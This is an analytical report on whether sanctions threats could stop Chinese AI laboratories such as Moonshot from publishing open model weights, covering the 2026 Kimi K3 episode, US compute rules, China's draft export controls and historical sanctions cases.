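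The Chinese government's behaviour in the spring of 2026 gives a better idea of what the laws can do. Between March 2025 and April 2026 the US Treasury had sanctioned five teapot refineries, including the large Hengli refinery in Dalian, for buying Iranian oil. It had also warned two Chinese banks by letter about transactions connected with Iran. On 2 May China's commerce ministry issued its first blocking order, which forbade anyone in China to recognise, enforce or comply with the sanctions on the refineries.

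Only days earlier, however, China's financial regulator had quietly advised the largest banks to suspend new yuan loans to the same five companies, according to The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. It also told them not to call in existing loans. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. But it fits the earlier behaviour of China's big state banks, which have complied with American sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even Hong Kong officials to keep their access to dollars.

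If the account is right, Beijing defied the sanctions in public while letting its most exposed companies obey them in part. A government that has publicly committed to refusing may still let a company comply if nobody has to announce it. A laboratory, for example, could delay a release and blame technical problems.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law would probably not stop Moonshot from withholding its own model under foreign pressure. The law applies much more naturally to a cloud company that cuts off Moonshot, and Moonshot could always claim commercial reasons. But Beijing has more direct ways to control founders. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, and barred the two co-founders from leaving China, according to Clubic's *Moonshot AI s'exporte à Singapour*. Founders who expect such treatment may fear Beijing more than the loss of foreign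 sales.

### How exposed are the AI developers?

The more a developer depends on foreign customers, dollars, computing and investors, the more it has to lose from American sanctions. State backing can offset some of these losses, and it also gives the government more influence over the company. The table compares Moonshot and three other developers of open models. Much of the information comes from anonymous sources, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral do not publish full accounts.

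| Exposure | Moonshot | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign revenue | Growing; share unknown | Unknown | About 13% of group revenue from international commerce in the year to March 2025; foreign share of AI sales unknown | Share from outside Europe unknown |
| Dollar finance | Plans to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong with help from Western banks | Latest round reported in yuan; other financing unknown | Shares listed in New York; dollar bonds | American venture capital; other dollar finance unknown |
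| Overseas cloud | Heavy use for training; exact share unknown | Unknown | Some reported use in Malaysia; amount unknown | Sells through American cloud companies; depends on Nvidia chips |
| Foreign investors | Some likely; share unknown | None named in the latest round; full list unknown | Many, through public markets | ASML of the Netherlands, Nvidia and American funds |
| State backing | State-owned China Mobile is an investor | Direct state stake unknown | Small state stakes in some subsidiaries; wider support unknown | France's public investment bank is an investor |

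Moonshot now has a lot to lose. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and sales, rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, and it is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026). TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征* reports that API access brought in more than 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue in June and that its number of paying users abroad was growing.

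Some of Moonshot's income from open weights could come from American companies. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that hosts the model commercially to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30 percent share of revenue. A Treasury listing would stop American companies from paying Moonshot, which would reduce its gain from publishing weights as well as threaten the rest of its business. An Entity List designation alone would not prohibit those payments.

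Moonshot is probably most vulnerable to sanctions through its Hong Kong share sale. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* names Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank among the banks working on it. If the Treasury listed Moonshot, the two American banks would have to withdraw, and Deutsche Bank would probably follow rather than risk its access to dollars. The threat will be much weaker once Moonshot has raised the money. The sale could also fail for other reasons. Z.ai's shares have fallen more than 85 percent from their June peak, and China's securities regulator has reportedly told banks informally to pause new listings, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

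Investors do not seem to have taken the threat of sanctions very seriously. *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, by Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 22 July that he was considering both a trade blacklisting and sanctions. Moonshot has since completed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, up from $31.5 billion earlier in the summer. The success of Kimi K3 could explain the rise even if investors feared sanctions, but they evidently did not think severe sanctions were likely.

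Suppose sanctions would cut Moonshot's value by a fifth, or $10 billion, and its owners put the chance of being sanctioned at 5 percent. The expected loss would be $500 million. Under the rule above, they would publish any model whose release they thought was worth more than that, even before considering Beijing's reaction. At a 30 percent chance, the expected loss would be $3 billion, and the decision would be much harder.

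Moonshot's foreign investors are harder to assess. One backer, HSG, was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated, and it is unclear from the reports whose money HSG invested. American rules have also restricted new US investment in developers of advanced Chinese models since January 2025, so Washington cannot threaten to withdraw money that the rules have already kept out.

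Beijing is reducing this kind of exposure too. It has pushed companies to give up offshore holding companies before listing, and Moonshot is dissolving its Cayman Islands holding company and moving investors' shares to its main Chinese company, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. The change would leave fewer of Moonshot's assets under foreign jurisdiction and give Chinese regulators more control.

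Alibaba also has much to lose, because sanctions could hurt its shops, payments and cloud services as well as its AI business. It is therefore the Chinese developer most like Total. But it already withholds the weights of its newest flagship model, so a threat against it might change little. Sanctions would also hurt American shareholders and the many American merchants who buy from Alibaba's suppliers.

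Mistral depends most directly on American suppliers. National Law Review observes that every credible attempt at independent AI still relies on Nvidia hardware and mostly on American partners. The EU's blocking statute covers only the American laws listed in its annex, which mostly concern Cuba and Iran, so it would not protect Mistral unless the EU amended it. Washington's reluctance to punish an ally probably protects Mistral better.

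DeepSeek looks the hardest of the four to coerce, though this judgement rests on limited information. Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* reports that it was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan, about $12 billion, from backers including Tencent and the battery maker CATL. If it can raise enough money in China, losing access to American banks would matter little. American officials say it trained a recent model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, so a supply ban could still hurt it. But Washington already bans the export of those chips to China, so DeepSeek cannot regain legal access to them by withholding a model unless Washington offers to relax the ban.

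## Have sanctions threats stopped any release of frontier weights?

There is no publicly known case of a sanctions threat stopping a laboratory from publishing frontier weights. The closest case was in July 2026, when American officials threatened Chinese AI developers in the days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 but before it released the weights. Moonshot published them as scheduled. But the US government had not asked it to withhold them, so the episode is weak evidence about how a laboratory would respond to that demand.

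### From announcement to release

The main events took eleven days:

- On Thursday 16 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, with the weights to follow on 27 July. In Beijing it was already Friday, the day to which Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, date the company's own announcement. By Sunday, demand was so heavy that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers.
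- On Monday 20 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open-source models. Officials soon distanced themselves from the report, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).
- On Tuesday 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that Washington would examine the best-known Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property. If it found theft, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them". He also said that the administration supported open-source models.
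- On Wednesday 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand. According to Stan (2026), in *White House*, he also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it had trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers.
- Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) dates the post to 23 July, though another report had him raising both measures on 22 July.
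- On Monday 27 July, Moonshot published the weights. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, confirms the day and describes the model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight release up to then.

On the day of the release, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) called the threats "typical acts of artificial intelligence hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests. It did not specify those measures. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that, in a separate statement the same day, the ministry demanded that Washington withdraw a new 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The threat to AI companies was one of several disputes between the two governments that week.

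The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to be copies. This is somewhat plausible if Kratsios meant Fable 5, because Washington cut off foreign access to that model for almost three weeks from 12 June, which left Moonshot little time to train on its answers before 16 July. But a developer can use a stronger model's answers in the last stage of training, when a small amount of good data helps, and it may have access through American accounts. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

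### Why withholding the weights would not have helped Moonshot

Both accusations concerned things Moonshot had allegedly already done. Moonshot could not undo them by keeping the weights private, and no American official offered to drop the matter in return.

The rule for a company's choice in the previous section assumed that giving way removes the risk of sanctions. Suppose instead that it only lowers the risk. Let p₁ be the chance of sanctions, as the company sees it, if it publishes the weights, and p₀ the chance if it withholds them. L is still the loss from sanctions, G the gain from publishing and H the penalty at home for obeying. Withholding then pays only if

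(p₁ − p₀)L > G + H

The earlier figure for Moonshot's loss from sanctions was $10 billion. If Moonshot put the chance of sanctions at 12 percent with publication and 10 percent without, its expected loss would be $1.2 billion if it published the weights and $1 billion if it withheld them, so withholding would save only $200 million. If the two chances were equal, withholding would save nothing, however severe the sanctions.

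Publication may have slightly raised the risk of sanctions, because free weights take customers from American laboratories and made Kimi K3 harder for the US government to ignore. Bessent's support for open source suggested that it did not. Moonshot had six days between his first threat and the planned release, which is very little time to negotiate with a foreign government.

The threat can also be judged by whether it achieved what Bessent did demand, an end to illicit distillation. American commerce officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official quoted by Khaleej Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic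 has linked almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, and has named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible.

The American laboratories' own defences seem to have had more effect than the threat of sanctions. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of Reuters' reporting, relays a source's claim that Moonshot found it harder to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and began distilling Google's and Meta's instead. If so, distillation has moved to other suppliers, much as trade does under sanctions. One modest sign that Chinese developers take the legal risk seriously is that some asked China's industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output, according to a person familiar with the discussions who spoke to Reuters.

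### No sanctions on Moonshot so far

By early December 2026, the United States had not put Moonshot on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names all seven companies added in November, and Moonshot is not among them. There are no reports of a Treasury listing either, and American banks have been preparing Moonshot's Hong Kong share sale.

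The trade truce that kept DeepSeek off the Entity List probably helped protect Moonshot too, and American companies may have helped as well. According to Beijing's statement of 27 July, almost 200 US start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, argued for embracing Chinese AI. A listing would have hurt some of the firms Washington says it wants to protect.

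Moonshot did not become more cautious. It unveiled K3.1 Pro in October and published the model's weights on 4 November, more than three months after the sanctions threats.

Other laboratories might have withheld a model's weights because of what happened in July, and outsiders would probably not know. The obvious candidate is Alibaba, which sells Qwen4-Max only through an API. But Alibaba had a good reason to keep the weights private even without a threat, because it runs a large cloud business and earns more from a model that customers cannot run elsewhere.

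### The November rule on overseas computing

In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict China's access to computing power instead. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) dates the announcement to 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It addresses a gap in the chip controls, which stopped Chinese laboratories from importing the best American chips but not from renting time on them in data centres abroad. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), The Information had reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to the development of Kimi K3.

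A supplier now needs an export licence to ship advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit for all these companies combined is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

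By a rough calculation, a data centre at the limit, with 750 H100 chips, would need a little over two years to train one of the largest Chinese models, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 750 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Lower-precision arithmetic might cut the time to one year, which would still be far too slow for a laboratory that releases a major model every six months.

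The rule had cut off little by early December. Commerce Department guidance issued on 1 December gives some operators already serving Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, VOA reports. The department will review each request separately. But companies are already adjusting. Data centres in Asia are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times. Moonshot, which rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers, is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information.

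### How much the rule has delayed

The forecasts of delays at Moonshot and Z.ai come from a Reuters report of 26 November. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, Kimi K4 could slip from about January 2027 to mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

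The rule had only just taken effect and gave existing providers time to get licences, so it cannot have caused GLM-5.5 to miss November. Part of the earlier delay came from companies' defences against distillation, which involve no sanctions. Only the possible further delay into 2027 would result from the rule.

These forecasts come from a few unnamed people. KIberblick, VOA and The Business Times all draw on the same Reuters report, so their agreement does not confirm it. People close to a laboratory may also have reasons to exaggerate, since a gloomy forecast could help the laboratory get scarce chips from Chinese suppliers or excuse a late product.

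Analysts who spoke on the record find the general picture plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly slow the smaller updates between flagship models, because developers use other models' answers late in training. He expects the limits on computing power to have a major impact on the first and largest stage of training, when a new flagship learns its basic abilities. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the move to Chinese chips could later leave the industry less exposed to foreign pressure.

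None of this is a change in publication policy, and there are no reports that either laboratory plans to withhold the weights of its next model because of the rule. If the time between Moonshot's flagship releases doubled, it would publish two in two years instead of four, and anyone could still download both. The delay has some value to a government worried about hacking, but only until the weights come out, because software companies could use the extra months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before anyone can exploit them with an open one.

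A shortage of computing power could even strengthen the case for publishing. In July, Moonshot had to turn away subscribers within days because it could not serve them all. Open weights let other companies run the model on their own chips, and K3's licence could still earn Moonshot revenue from the larger hosts. But a laboratory that can do only one expensive training run a year might want to keep the result to itself. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

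### China's draft controls on model weights

The policy change that looks most like restraint came from China. On 16 October, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 entries to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of the 23 entries that concern AI, the draft would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

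The draft would require a licence for the core technology of any model that reaches one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and the methods used to speed up training. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. ChinaTalk (2026) notes that the draft names no ranking body and that the top ten could refer to overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency or the number of calls worldwide. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if it is well behind the frontier.

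The draft treats open releases much more leniently than these thresholds suggest. It proposes automatic licences for them, which would let companies export almost as soon as they file, according to the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Selling access through an app or API would not count as exporting the model, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

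Oddly, a laboratory might therefore need a full licence to share its weights privately with one foreign cloud company, but only an automatic one to publish them. According to Shivam, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned that compliance requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud providers, and said it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice.

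The proposed export bans could be a more serious obstacle to release. One covers AI that exceeds set thresholds for generating malicious code and changing it to escape detection. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, so they would not exempt a model from this ban. If officials decided that the ban covered a general model with strong hacking capabilities, they could block the release of its weights. There is no sign that they have done so.

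The ministry says the AI controls are mainly meant to keep the technology safe and under human control, and to encourage open source and international cooperation. It links the attacks it fears to technologies such as the malicious-code tools, but gives no comparable explanation for the two-trillion-parameter threshold. ChinaTalk counts the controls on frontier models among those that seem mainly intended to protect Chinese intellectual property.

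### What has happened since the consultation

The public comment period closed on 15 November, but the controls are not yet final. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, said the final scope was still to be determined. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

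One part of the announcement, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register an export of any listed technology with the commerce ministry beforehand, even if the export had already begun. Registration gives the ministry information about what is leaving the country, but it is not a licence. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

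Registration does not seem to have stopped any release so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, registered and completed open releases within a week. State media have an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, but Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro also suggests that registration isn't stopping releases. The model has three trillion parameters, well above the proposed threshold, and its weights came out nineteen days after the draft.

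The draft may even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories have a reason to publish their largest models before the catalogue becomes final, because published weights would stay outside the controls.

### Did American pressure contribute?

The draft came less than three months after the July threats, so the two may be connected. American pressure seems to have led to a Chinese export control before. In 2020, according to the Straits Times, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business to a US company. But that control strengthened China's bargaining position, because it gave Beijing a say in a sale that Washington was demanding.

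The ministry says the 2026 revision is routine and not aimed at any country. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats this. The denial is weak evidence, because Beijing would be unlikely to admit to acting under American pressure.

The contents of the draft are better evidence. American officials had complained about distillation and Chinese companies' use of banned chips, but the draft restricts neither and promises easier approval for open releases. This suggests that Beijing was not trying to satisfy Washington. The draft requires a licence when a listed technology comes under foreign ownership, which would give officials a clearer way to stop deals like Meta's purchase of Manus. The ministry also promises extra help for technology transfers between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. These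 provisions suit a government that wants to decide which foreigners get Chinese technology, and on what terms.

The draft also covers twelve solar and five biomedical technologies unrelated to Kimi K3. The ministry says it consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies beforehand. Those consultations may have started before July. American pressure could have added to Beijing's reasons for controlling AI technology, but there is little sign that Beijing was granting a request from Washington.

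### How a researcher might score the episode

Hufbauer and colleagues' scale counts a product of at least 9 as a success. The score for this episode depends mostly on what the researcher thinks the US government wanted.

| Assumed American goal | Policy result | Contribution of sanctions | Product | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights of Kimi K3 private | 1 | 2 | 2 | Failure |
| Limit what Chinese laboratories gain from American chips and models | 3 | 3 | 9 | Success |

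If the goal was to keep Kimi K3 private, the result scores 1, because anyone can download the model. The threats made little or no difference, so their contribution scores 2. A careful researcher might exclude this case, because the US government never demanded that the model stay private.

The more generous score comes from treating the July threats and the November rule as one campaign to stop Chinese laboratories from using American help to catch up. Moonshot has given up the Indonesian deal and expects to slow down if it loses its foreign computing, so a researcher could say that Washington partly achieved its goal and that its measures contributed substantially. Those two judgments are just enough for the campaign to count as a success, even though Moonshot and Z.ai have not changed how they publish.

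The case no longer counts as a success if the researcher credits the delays mainly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation, because the contribution of sanctions then falls to 2 and the product to 6. Counting China's draft as the concession would not make it a success either. The draft leaves releases of open weights largely unrestricted, so its policy result could hardly score above 2, and even a decisive contribution from sanctions would bring the product only to 8.

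Pape would reject the generous score for another reason, since a laboratory that trains more slowly because it has fewer chips has conceded nothing.

Other sanctions datasets would record different parts of the episode. TIES could include Bessent's warning in July even though no sanctions on Moonshot followed, while the Global Sanctions Data Base could include at most the November rule.

The score also depends on when it is assigned. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in January, on its usual schedule, the main evidence for a partial success will disappear, which would lower the policy result to 2 and the generous score from 9 to 6.

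## How likely are sanctions to stop a future release, and what would raise the odds?

No government has publicly threatened to sanction a laboratory for releasing a model's weights, so any estimate of the effect of such a threat has to combine the general sanctions record with what a developer would gain and lose by publishing.

### When a developer holds back

A developer holds back if the extra risk of sanctions from publishing (p), times the loss they would cause (L), is greater than its gain from publishing (G) plus any penalty at home for obeying (H). Its government can weaken the threat further by covering a share s of the losses, so that the condition becomes

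p(1 − s)L > G + H

The table applies this to two invented firms. One is worth about $50 billion, like Moonshot, and depends on foreign customers and investors. The other has state backing and sells mostly at home.

| Illustrative figures | Market-dependent firm | State-backed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sanctions if it publishes | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of sanctions if it withholds | 5% | 5% |
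| Loss from sanctions | $15 billion | $4 billion |
| Share of the loss its government covers | None | Half |
| Gain from publishing | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Penalty at home for obeying | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected loss it avoids by withholding | $3.75 billion | $0.5 billion |
| What it gives up by withholding | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Decision | Withholds | Publishes |

The market-dependent firm withholds the weights if publishing them would raise the risk of sanctions by more than about 17 percentage points. The state-backed firm would publish however much the risk rose, because even if sanctions were certain, they would cost it only $2 billion after compensation, half the $4 billion it would lose by withholding the weights.

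Beijing could also reverse the first firm's decision just by raising the penalty for obeying above $1.75 billion, or by promising to cover more than a third of the firm's losses. The sender therefore has to predict how the firm's government will react as well as what the firm stands to lose.

### A starting rate and three estimates

Nobody can observe these quantities for a real laboratory, so the historical record is still the better starting point. The political scientist Dursun Peksen says in a 2019 commentary for the Center for a New American Security, *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?*, that scholars agree conventional trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change in the target's behaviour about 40 percent of the time. He puts the rate for most targeted sanctions at about 20 percent.

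A reasonable starting rate for a threat against one laboratory is 20 percent, because the sanctions would be targeted and the rate is close to the 19 percent left in the older collection after Pape removed the cases settled by force. It is still somewhat generous, because "some meaningful change" includes partial concessions, while a laboratory either publishes a file or doesn't.

Four features of the dispute then move the estimate:

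- Rivalry lowers it. The effect is strongest when the target is the Chinese government, which expects more disputes with Washington. A company thinks more about money, but its government may not let it give in.
- The size of China's economy lowers it, because Beijing can retaliate and Washington knows this.
- A narrow demand raises it slightly. Withholding one model is a small request by the standards of past sanctions, but there is no halfway point at which the two sides could settle.
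- Acting at the threat stage raises it, since targets that are likely to yield often do so before sanctions begin. The increase should be modest, because many threats fail too.

The estimates below assume a sender explicitly threatens sanctions before the weights are public. Success means the target keeps them private for at least a year because of the threat. It doesn't count as success if a laboratory withholds a model for commercial reasons.

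| Scenario | Demand | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The United States against one Chinese firm | Withhold one named model | 10–25% |
| The United States against the Chinese state | Stop all Chinese releases of frontier weights | 2–8% |
| A broad coalition including China against a lone releaser | Withhold one named model | 50–80% |

These ranges are judgements, not the output of a statistical model. Someone else looking at the same evidence could reasonably halve or double either of the first two.

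For a single Chinese firm, the top of the range applies to a company like Moonshot in the weeks before a share sale that needs American banks. The bottom applies to DeepSeek, or to Moonshot once it has raised the money. The estimate assumes that the US government threatens sanctions. The trade truce has made that less likely, so the chance that sanctions policy stops any given Chinese release is lower than the table suggests.

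For the Chinese state, the better starting point is Hufbauer's finding that economic pressure without force succeeded in fewer than 9 percent of cases against adversaries. That figure already reflects rivalry, so lowering it again for rivalry would double-count it. China's size and the breadth of the demand reduce the odds further. Beijing's own interest in controlling powerful models raises them a little, since a private deal might let both governments claim they had acted for their own reasons.

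The coalition estimate starts from Peksen's 40 percent because a coalition that includes both the United States and China could threaten broad trade and financial measures. The estimate is higher than 40 percent because the releaser would have few other places to buy chips, rent computing or raise money. South Korea gave way in 1976 under much less pressure. But Iraq kept Kuwait in 1990 despite sanctions from nearly every trading partner, and the odds would probably be below this range against a government as isolated as North Korea's. They would probably also be below it against an American laboratory with Washington's support, since the coalition would then be sanctioning the world's largest economy.

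### What happens with several publishers

A threat also has to work on every developer that could publish an equally capable model. If five developers decide independently and each holds back with probability q, the chance that all five hold back is q⁵. That chance is 59 percent at q = 0.9, 17 percent at q = 0.7, and about one in a thousand at q = 0.25, the top of the range for a single Chinese firm. To have an even chance that none of the five publishes, the sender would need about an 87 percent chance of deterring each one.

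If Beijing decided for four Chinese laboratories and the fifth was abroad, only two independent decisions would be needed. The chance that all five laboratories withheld their weights would then be 81 percent at q = 0.9 and 49 percent at q = 0.7. But this helps only if Beijing is likely to agree. If the chance of agreement is 5 percent for Beijing and 90 percent for the laboratory abroad, the combined chance is 4.5 percent.

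Developers who share beliefs about a threat also make more similar decisions. If Washington had recently sanctioned one developer for a release, all the others would take the next threat more seriously. Suppose that half the time all five believe the threat and hold back, and half the time they all doubt it and each independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back. Each developer's average chance of holding back is still 90 percent, but the chance that all five hold back rises from 59 to 66 percent.

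Early successes can make the remaining laboratories harder to deter, because of competition. If four of five laboratories have withheld their models, the fifth would have the only open model at the frontier if it published, so publishing would be more valuable to it. If that reduced its chance of holding back from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance that all five hold back would fall to 0.9⁴ × 0.6, or 39 percent.

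### Designing a better threat

Announcing the rule before a laboratory trains the model gives the sender more time and makes it easier for the laboratory to withhold the weights. At that point the laboratory can still plan to earn its money through an API, and it has not promised developers an open release. If it withholds the weights after making that promise, it also loses developers' trust, so G is higher.

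However, early warning gives a target time to find ways around sanctions, which is why Peksen recommends sanctions that do major damage immediately. Moonshot is already looking for Chinese chips and moving its ownership onshore. Two years' notice would give it time to do much more of this, so announcing the rule a few months before training probably makes more sense.

The rule also needs a threshold that both sides can measure. Computing power is the usual choice, but a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year as training becomes more efficient. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes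 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a laboratory could then publish an equally capable model while staying far below a limit of 10²⁵.

A sender could instead set the threshold by performance on a private test. This would track capability more closely, but someone would have to run the model before the weights are released. Outsiders can do that when a laboratory first offers the model through an API, though in Moonshot's case this has left less than two weeks for testing, a decision and a reply.

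The firm also needs assurance that it won't be sanctioned if it withholds the weights. If the market-dependent firm still faced a 20 percent risk of sanctions over distillation after withholding them, withholding would reduce its expected loss by only $1.5 billion, so it would publish them. For the threat to work, Washington would have to settle the distillation dispute separately or promise not to use sanctions for it, either of which would give up some leverage over distillation.

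Governments that impose sanctions often neglect to plan for lifting them. In the preface to their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues criticize governments for not planning properly to unwind sanctions and restore normal trade in Haiti, Panama and Iraq.

### Rewards and the case of Libya

A sender can also offer a reward R, which adds to the left side of the condition:

p(1 − s)L + R > G + H

The state-backed firm in the table would need a reward of more than $3.5 billion to withhold the weights. Licences for advanced chips might be worth that much, but the firm could use the chips to train a stronger model. Other laboratories might also announce open releases, hoping to be paid to cancel them.

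Libya is the best-known recent case of a government giving up a dangerous technology in a deal that included sanctions relief. The United States had sanctioned Libya for years over terrorism, and bombed it in April 1986. In 1992 the UN Security Council added sanctions to make Libya hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which had killed 270 people. Libya handed them over in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In 2003 Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion, and the UN lifted the sanctions. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

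Scholars and politicians disagree about why Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to disarm. President George W. Bush credited the invasion of Iraq. The timing gives this some support. Libya approached Britain about its weapons in March 2003, just before the invasion began, and announced its decision six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein.

Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* also considers how much diplomacy and Libya's internal politics and economy mattered. Secret talks between Libya and the United States, in which Britain played a significant part, had started late in Bill Clinton's presidency, well before the Iraq war. Libya's oil industry needed foreign investment, which American sanctions discouraged. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan uranium centrifuges, which made the programme much harder to hide.

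Under Pape's timing rule, Libya's disarmament would probably count as a success for the threat of force, because Libya had lived with American sanctions since the 1980s and agreed to disarm only months after the invasion of Iraq. But fear of invasion doesn't explain why Libya had already handed over the Lockerbie suspects in 1999. Most plausibly, sanctions and the prospect of relief made Gaddafi want a deal, and the war and the intercepted ship affected when he agreed to disarm. If so, Libya is only modest evidence that economic pressure can work without force.

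The step-by-step exchange is the most useful part of the Libyan precedent. Libya received some relief after each major concession, so neither side had to trust the other with the whole deal at once. A deal over weights would need to be even more gradual. Libya shipped its nuclear equipment to the United States, but a laboratory that withholds its weights still has the file and could publish it the day after collecting its reward. The sender would therefore have to provide the reward in instalments for as long as it wanted the weights kept private.

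Libya's later history makes such promises harder to believe. In 2011 NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels overthrew and killed him. That year North Korea's government said Libya had been tricked into disarming. Beijing could likewise doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

### Bringing other governments in

Moonshot would lose more if other governments joined the sanctions. Under US sanctions alone, it could still try to rent computing power and sell to customers in Europe. If European and Asian governments joined in, it would have to rely on China.

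China's participation would matter most, because it would change the penalty at home as well as the losses abroad. If Beijing stopped compensating the state-backed firm and instead fined it $3 billion for publishing, the fine would exceed the firm's $1 billion gain, so it would hold back even without foreign sanctions. Domestic law would provide most of the deterrence, and foreign sanctions would mainly deter developers in countries outside the agreement.

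Several published proposals would build such an agreement around trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them on its developers. Participating countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

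Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign governments meet international safety standards, and can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not. This gives airlines a reason to want their governments to regulate them properly.

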